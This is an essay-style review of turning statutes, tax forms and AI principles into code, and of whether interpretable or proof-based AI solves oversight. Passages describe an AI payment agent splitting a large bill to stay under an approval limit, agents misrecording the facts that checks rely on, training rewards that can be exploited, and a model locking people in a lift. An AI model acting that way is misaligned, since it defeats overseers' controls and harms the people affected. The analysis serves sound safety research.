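A perfect score on 51 returns is strong evidence that the program handles common situations, but those returns exercised only 73% of the alternative routes through the code. Han and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing Claude Opus 5.5's functions with the reference versions for 50 randomly chosen boxes. They proved that the two versions would always agree for 43 of the boxes, and for each of the other seven they found an input on which the versions differed.

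Six of the seven differences were Claude's mistakes. In the Virginia form, for instance, it looked for the label "SpouseDOB" when the file used "SpouseDOB:" with a colon, so no spouse would have received the exemption for people over 65. The seventh was a mistake in the reference version, which gave some widowed taxpayers $400,000 where the instructions specify $200,000. A repair process that assumed the reference was correct would have introduced this error into a program that had been right.

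Han and colleagues worked from tax forms and their instructions because these need much less interpretation than statutes. Tax officials have already decided what each rule on a form means and broken the calculation into numbered steps. The program therefore follows the tax authority's reading of the law, and it would pass every test even if the form contained an error.

### Nine readings of ten provisions

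Statutes leave more to the encoder's judgment. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, asked nine language models to encode ten provisions of EU law, including rules on data protection, unfair contract terms and prohibited uses of AI. They then looked for cases on which two encodings gave different answers, which they could do without having a correct encoding. This is close to what Morris proposed after the copyright experiment, except that nobody fixed an interpretation beforehand.

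The method first has a language model match the concepts in two encodings, so that "processing is necessary for a contract" in one lines up with the equivalent condition in the other. A solver then finds every combination of facts on which the two disagree. In logical notation, if f and g are the two encodings, it looks for facts x with

f(x) ⊕ g(x) = true

where ⊕ means that exactly one of the two is true. Finally, a language model turns selected combinations into short stories that a lawyer can judge.

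Of 304 pairs of encodings with enough in common to compare, about half disagreed on at least one combination of facts. As in Graus's study, encodings with similar structure could still disagree. One disagreement concerned Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which bans systems that use biometric data to sort people by race but has an exception that mentions law enforcement. Four models treated any law enforcement use as exempt, while four others also required that the police had acquired the data lawfully.

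| Use by police | Data lawfully acquired | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| Yes | No | Allowed | Prohibited |
| No | No | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The solver picks out the middle row. Vernie and Grabmair note that the European Commission and civil society groups also read the exception differently, so the models had found a real dispute without anyone having to know about it in advance. Another disagreement arose because the model Kimi K2.5 mistakenly required two conditions for a contract term to count as not individually negotiated, when either was enough.

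That second example also contains an error the method could not find. Kimi and another model, GLM-5.1, both treated the test for pre-drafted terms as the full definition of "not individually negotiated", although the directive gives it as only one way a term can qualify. Because the two agreed on this point, no case separated them. Vernie and Grabmair acknowledge that errors shared by encodings "stay invisible".

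### Will better models solve this?

Newer models have replaced most of those tested in these studies. Graus tested GPT-5.1 with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and that model is now several versions old, as are GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 from the EU comparison. GPT-6.2 and Fable 5.2 have since succeeded GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, which Han and colleagues tested in autumn 2026. Graus's figure of about 50% therefore probably understates what current models can do.

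Better models should help most with the second check. They are less likely to mistype a label or confuse "and" with "or", and they can test their own code. They might also read the law better, especially if they receive the whole regulation. Vernie and Grabmair gave their models only the text of one article, without the definitions elsewhere in the law that a lawyer would consult. But no model can settle the disagreement between the Commission and its critics over Article 5 by reading it better.

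Heydari and Leowald propose to train models specifically for this work, rewarding them when the kernel accepts their programs. They seem too optimistic in describing the kernel's check as a perfect reward signal that a model can't exploit. In their example of German deadlines, the kernel confirms that a deadline never falls before the event that started the period, and that moving it to a working day never makes it earlier. A program that made every period one day too long would satisfy both constraints. Heydari and Leowald would also test programs against worked examples from legal commentaries, which might well catch that error, but training would still reward a misreading that no example covered. They have not yet compared the design with existing systems.

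### When all the encodings agree

The strongest hope for autoformalization is that it lets people compare independent encodings with little time and computing. Vernie and Grabmair's whole project used about five million tokens (a token is a piece of text, often a short word) and reduced the disagreements to 148 brief stories for ten provisions. A lawyer could read 15 such stories about an article in a morning. An agency could do the same before a benefit rule took effect and record which reading it chose and why.

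*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, also describes a way to look for mistakes with only one model. The model encodes a provision, translates the code back into English and encodes that English again. A formal tool then compares the two encodings. They tested this on Texas statutes about transport and wildlife. A difference between the encodings shows that something went wrong in translation. But if the model misread the statute at the start, the English version will state the misreading clearly, and the second encoding will probably match the first.

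Shared errors limit how much extra encodings can help. Suppose that in a certain kind of case each encoding has a 10% chance of an accidental error, independent of the others, and that there is also a 5% chance of something that misleads them all, such as a definition in another statute. With s for the shared risk and p for the accidental one, the chance that all n encodings give the same wrong answer to a yes-or-no question is

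s + (1 − s) × pⁿ

| Number of encodings | Chance that all are wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% |
| 2 | 6.0% |
| 3 | 5.1% |
| 9 | 5.0% |

The figures are invented, but the pattern holds for any shared risk. A second encoding helps a lot, a third helps a little, and the next six add almost nothing. Language models could share a large risk because they are trained on much of the same text and often receive the same prompt. Using human encoders wouldn't remove the problem, because people also make the same errors as each other, as happened with the overly strict bankruptcy tools.

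Encodings must have different origins to reduce the shared risk. One model could work from the statute alone and another from the statute with its regulations and case law. A lawyer who represents claimants could write out the expected answers for twenty difficult clients. When Han and colleagues used proofs to compare Claude's version of the tax rules with a human reference that came from a different source, they found errors in both.

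The choice of source text matters at least as much as the number of encoders. If an Australian official had given nine language models the Robodebt agency's instructions instead of the statute, all nine would presumably have divided annual pay by 26. The solver would have found no disagreement among them, so no lawyer would have received a case like Carla's.

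## Does a system that is interpretable by construction solve the oversight problem?

Some researchers want AI systems in general to have what the builders of legal rule bases wanted, a form that people can read and check. A system is interpretable by construction if it is built so that people can read how it reaches its outputs without later analysis. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for such systems. It argues against relying on "black boxes", models that are too complicated for anyone to understand or that their owners keep secret. People often add a second model to explain a black box, but the second can't be right about the first in every case, because then nobody would need the first. An explanation that matches the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the reader doesn't know in which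 cases. An interpretable model doesn't need a second model to explain it, because people can read the model that the computer runs.

Rudin's main example was COMPAS, a commercial program used in American bail and parole decisions to predict whether the police will arrest someone again. It requires more than 130 pieces of information. An algorithm that searches data for if-then patterns found three rules that predicted equally well using only age and the number of past crimes. Short rules also leave less room for data-entry mistakes. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in a form with 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is, and many judges may not know this. A judge who read the three rules could see at once that they ignore it too.

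Rudin made the claim about accuracy mainly for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages and convictions. On a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results helped more, because it let the team find and correct problems in the data.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, also wanted mathematical proof. They proposed that powerful AI should run only if it comes with a proof that it meets a specification set by people, and that special hardware should refuse to run anything else. Neural networks could discover useful methods, but the final system people used would generally be ordinary code. They argue that even a superintelligent AI "can't do what is provably impossible". Proofs can be extremely hard to find, but they are easy to check, and a checker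 for one widely used proof system is only 300 lines long.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of approaches with three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows how far the AI meets the specification. The AI itself can remain unreadable, but people have to understand the world model and the specification. The proposal therefore differs from Rudin's, although both are meant to allow oversight through something people can inspect.

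Two proposals would use law as the specification for AI behavior. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Wiles, 2026) argues that we can govern a system without understanding its reasoning by stating what it must, may and must not do and checking whether it complied. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering every AI agent to a legally responsible person. Software would check each of the agent's acts as it happened against machine-readable contracts and laws, and could withdraw the agent's authority.

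### Reading, predicting and judging

Being able to read a system, predict what it will do, and tell whether it does the right thing are three different abilities, though they are easy to confuse. Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its bills under one rule.

```
the agent may make a payment
   if the payment is at most 10,000
   or a manager has approved it
```

Anyone can read this rule and predict that it will allow a payment of 9,000 and block an unapproved payment of 30,000. An engineer could prove that no unapproved payment above 10,000 goes through. But the agent can settle a bill for 30,000 in three payments of 10,000, and the rule allows each of them. The company presumably wanted a manager to see every large bill, so the rule does the wrong thing even though people can read it and predict what it will do. Nobody had defined what counts as one payment, and the programmers who issued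 mock speeding tickets had the same problem with what counts as one offence.

The company could instead limit the total that the agent pays each supplier in a month. The result would then depend on which firms count as the same supplier, and on who gives the program that information. Whether two firms are the same supplier is a judgement that the program takes as a plain fact, as the citizenship program does with "of good character".

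The apartment-price experiments showed that people's ability to predict a system's output is also a poor guide to whether they will notice its mistakes. Rudin's team found errors by interpreting its models, but it was looking for them and could go back to the data.

### Would a hand-built system be easier to understand?

The system also becomes harder for people to read as it grows. Each of XCON's 6,200 rules for configuring computers was a separate if-then statement, but the system as a whole became increasingly hard to change. In the toy benefit system, five clear rules were enough to hide the amendment that made Dev, the apprentice, lose his benefit.

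1a3orn, a writer on the forum LessWrong, offers a general reason for this in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*. 1a3orn thinks neural networks are hard to understand because of what they have learned, not because of the huge grids of numbers inside them, which people often blame. A language model trains on an enormous range of human writing, so it has to represent something about almost everything people write about. 1a3orn predicts that any machine learning model that could predict text as well would also be very hard to interpret at first.

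The prediction covers only models that learn, but one can extend the argument to hand-written systems. A rule base that could discuss tax law, chess and a friend's divorce would need to encode all that knowledge, which might take many millions of rules. A person who could read any one of those rules would still not understand what they did together.

Experience with rule bases only partly supports this. Some of the difficulty in the French tax system came from the odd conventions of its language, which had nothing to do with tax. A system's form therefore affects how hard it is to understand, and better design can help. Nobody has built a rule base with anything like a language model's range, so the claim about hand-written systems of equal ability is still a guess, though a plausible one.

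Rudin and 1a3orn don't really contradict each other. Three rules can match COMPAS because a person's age and criminal record apparently contain most of the information either model can use. There is no reason to expect even three thousand rules to match a model that writes software and answers medical questions.

Researchers are also trying to design language models with readable internal parts. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey from April 2026, reports that researchers had tested most of these designs only at small or moderate scale. Work on larger ones has continued, for example in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). Researchers can instead analyse an ordinary network after training, but according to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), it is largely unsolved whether this can support credible claims that a model contains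 no dangerous mechanism, even when outsiders have full access to the model. A design that makes a network somewhat more readable could therefore be valuable even if the network is still not fully understandable.

### What a proof leaves open

Proof avoids the problem of size, because a small program can check a proof that is too long for any person to read. But the proof shows only that the system meets its specification. Tegmark and Omohundro divided the work into four steps: discovering the knowledge and methods, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. In 2023 they called the last two "the really hard steps". They wanted people to keep control of the specification, with AI helping to make it complete.

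AI has since become much better at the two steps they thought were hard. The UK research agency ARIA runs the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed to put guaranteed safe AI into practice. In November 2025, ARIA dropped plans for a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models were likely to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway.

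The programme's revised plan dates from May 2026. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that as machines do more of the proving, people's trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. People therefore most need to audit these, and the programme is funding tools that would show them edge cases and hidden assumptions. It had also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does. Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely, and the programme is starting with cybersecurity.

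This moves the difficulty to writing the specification, a step that resembles encoding a statute. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is a vague predicate, with edge cases where people disagree about whether somebody has been harmed. They rank specifications from level 0, where there is no specification, to level 7, which would contain everything humans might want in every context. Hand-written rules for a few limited properties are at level 3.

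They also warn against replacing "harm" with something easier to measure. A substitute may work in ordinary cases but fail once a system optimises for it, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. Bench-Capon and Sergot objected to similar substitutes for "hard to heat", but most pensioners who apply under a heating rule just fill in the form. A capable AI agent that searches thousands of plans is much more likely to find the one with three payments of 10,000.

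The proof depends on the model of the world too. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a property proved for n steps will hold in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of error, the proof guarantees only a 37% chance that the result is correct after 1,000 steps. The true probability may be much higher, but the proof doesn't establish that.

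The rules also depend on the facts they are given. Wiles observes that when tax software produces illegal outcomes, the calculation is usually correct, but somebody has manipulated how real events were turned into accounting categories. An AI agent could make this problem worse. In a benefits office, the facts come from claimants, employers and officials, but an agent that pays bills might also record which firms are separate suppliers. The rules would then be applied to the agent's own account of what it did. A supplier register that the agent can't edit would help, but somebody has to maintain it.

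Wiles also asked GPT-4 to translate four English legal statements into executable rules. Three of the translations ran and looked plausible but stated the wrong norm, and two of these put an obligation on the wrong people. GPT-4 is an old model, so its failure rate is weak evidence about current ones. The errors still matter because a system that enforced those rules exactly would have treated innocent people as offenders.

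Blycha and colleagues cite Robodebt as an example of what happens when automated decisions lack adequate legal control. Their proposed check would have stopped Robodebt only if the encoded law required evidence of earnings in each fortnight. If the agency had encoded its own view that an annual average was enough, the check would have approved Carla's debt and recorded it as lawful.

### Written principles as statutes

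Some developers write the specification in ordinary language and let a neural network interpret it, which Dalrymple and colleagues place at level 2. In Anthropic's constitutional AI method, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. A model then judges which of two answers fits a principle better, and the developers use these judgements in further training. Anyone can read the principles, but the finished network doesn't execute them the way an inference engine executes a rule.

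*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) treats such principles as laws that need interpretation. In one example, GPT-4 controlled a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm people or to let them come to harm through inaction. When told that a deadly virus was outside, GPT-4 locked a couple in the lift to protect them. It later let them out, reasoning that keeping them there would do more harm. Both decisions rest on arguable readings of the first law.

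In a larger test, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution and asked five language models whether answers in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, the five models were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. One dissenter is enough to prevent unanimity, so this would happen in half of the conversations even if each model independently gave the minority answer only 13% of the time. But on the rule that an answer should show "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the models disagreed more than 85% of the time, close to the 94% expected if each had answered by tossing a coin.

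Disagreement usually fell when He and colleagues told the models how to interpret the rule, for instance by keeping to its wording or considering its purpose, but the size of the drop depended on the rule and the instruction. The instructions also need interpreting, as Hart pointed out about the canons that judges use. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) quotes him on this point when discussing constitutional AI, and suggests combining principles with examples. More agreement also doesn't prove that the shared reading is right, as with the copyright encoders who agreed on their terms in advance.

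*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) reports that different interpreters of the same AI constitution agreed only 73% of the time, and concludes that one can evaluate principles only together with whoever applies them. Kowalski's group met a similar problem with the abandoned baby, whose citizenship depended on how the engine interpreted "not".

A principle can also have a different effect when it appears alongside others. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on a simplified version of the 57 rules in OpenAI's specification for its models. Each model was asked whether a conversation broke any of the rules, and separately asked about one rule at a time. In one conversation, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and the AI says it generally is and suggests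 trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule on regulated advice when it saw that rule alone, but found no violation when it saw all the rules.

With two rules, the two methods conflicted in roughly 10–30% of conversations, depending on the model, and with all 57 they conflicted in 40–80%. Some of this increase could come from false alarms. If a model wrongly reports a violation in 1% of separate checks, and these errors are independent, 57 checks will produce at least one false report 44% of the time. However, Liao and colleagues also compared the verdicts rule by rule, and found that showing the model the full set significantly changed the verdicts on 65–79% of the rules, almost always making them more lenient.

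It isn't clear which verdicts are right. Lawyers also read a provision in light of the whole statute, and sometimes that properly softens it. But one of the rules that all six models applied more leniently forbids an AI to pursue objectives other than those it was given. Developers presumably don't want that rule to weaken when it appears alongside a rule about being concise. Someone who tests each rule separately would miss the change.

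*Statutory AI* (2026) replaces company-written principles with existing legal provisions. These provisions would have more public authority because legislatures passed them, but someone would still have to interpret them.

### How far does the comparison with law go?

Defenders of readable or provable AI can reasonably question lessons from benefit systems, partly because institutions caused much of the harm, and readable rules did help where outsiders could examine them in time, as in Missouri. This is a good argument for readable rules, but it doesn't show that readability solves oversight. AI systems will also belong to companies and governments, and some will have reasons to ignore a fault that anyone can see.

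A better reply is that some safety properties are much easier to specify than a statute. Tegmark and Omohundro deliberately start with those properties and leave requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" for later.

| Property | What somebody has to define | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets into a computer without valid credentials | Valid credentials | A thief uses a stolen password |
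| A DNA synthesiser never makes certain pathogens | A list of pathogens | A dangerous one isn't on the list |
| A chatbot never gives harmful advice | Harm, and what happens to people who follow the advice | People disagree about what counts as harm |

The first two definitions are far simpler than the rules for housing benefit, and meeting them would prevent serious damage even with the gaps in the last column. As practical evidence, Ammann points to seL4, an operating system core that its developers proved correct. Systems that used it, including a helicopter that carries people, withstood sustained attempts to break in, which is a harder test than most legal rule bases faced. Dalrymple and colleagues caution that attackers have broken into some verified systems by exploiting the hardware, which the proofs didn't cover.

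This reply therefore holds for narrow properties but not for the third row. A secure computer is still worth having whatever else an AI does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats specifying what a system should do, building it and verifying it as separate research problems.

Defenders can also reply that AI can now read and test large rule bases cheaply. A language model could compare each of Colorado's rules with the provision it came from, and could search for people like Dev who lose something when a new rule is added. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested in 2024 that AI could generate cases on which two candidate specifications differ, and Vernie and Grabmair have since generated such cases for EU law.

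This is a strong reply for faults that a person can recognise once they are pointed out. If a model flags that the payment rule allows three payments of 10,000, the manager can confirm it in a minute without trusting the model. A report that nothing is wrong is much weaker evidence unless it comes with a proof, because the manager then has to trust a model that nobody can fully read to check rules that people can read. Making testing easier also doesn't settle whether a foundling should lose her citizenship when her parents turn up.

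The comparison may even make AI look better than it is in one respect. As He and colleagues point out, legal systems have appeals, precedents and records of what legislators intended, while AI training has no comparable protections. A claimant had brought Terry Carney a case, so he could rule that averaging was unlawful. Usually nobody is in a position to bring such a challenge when a judge model misinterprets a principle during training.

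### The AI Act and rules that people wrote

European legislators had to decide whether systems that run on rules written by people need the same oversight as other AI. The EU's AI Act covers a system only if it "infers" how to generate its outputs. Under recital 12, in the Act's introductory text, the definition should exclude systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". But the same recital includes logic-based approaches that infer from encoded knowledge. A legal rule base fits both descriptions, because people write all its rules and an inference engine derives conclusions from them.

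The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) count expert systems and deductive engines as AI. They exclude programs that follow fixed human-written rules without machine learning or logic-based inference. Medical expert systems appear in both categories. The guidelines cite early diagnostic ones as a prominent example of AI, but later refer to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". A legal commentary, Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), concludes that the guidelines repeat and magnify the contradictions in the recital.

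On this test, the three rules for Anna's benefit would probably count as AI if they ran on an inference engine but probably not if a programmer put them in a spreadsheet, even though she would get the same decision either way. Robodebt's division by 26 closely resembles the guidelines' examples of basic data processing, so a European copy of the scheme might fall outside the Act. Yet the Act lists decisions about eligibility for essential public benefits among its high-risk uses. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties notes this in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, which objects to a similar exclusion for some simple statistical methods.

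Some exclusion is reasonable, since without one the Act might cover every spreadsheet in a government office. EU data protection law also gives people rights over automated decisions, whatever kind of program makes them. But it would be a mistake to justify the exclusion by assuming that rules written by people are safe, since people chose the rules in Robodebt, Colorado and Gothenburg. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the CJEU can settle what the definition means. Until it does, an agency would do better to base its oversight of a benefits program on how many people the program can wrongly refuse, rather than on whether it contains an inference engine.
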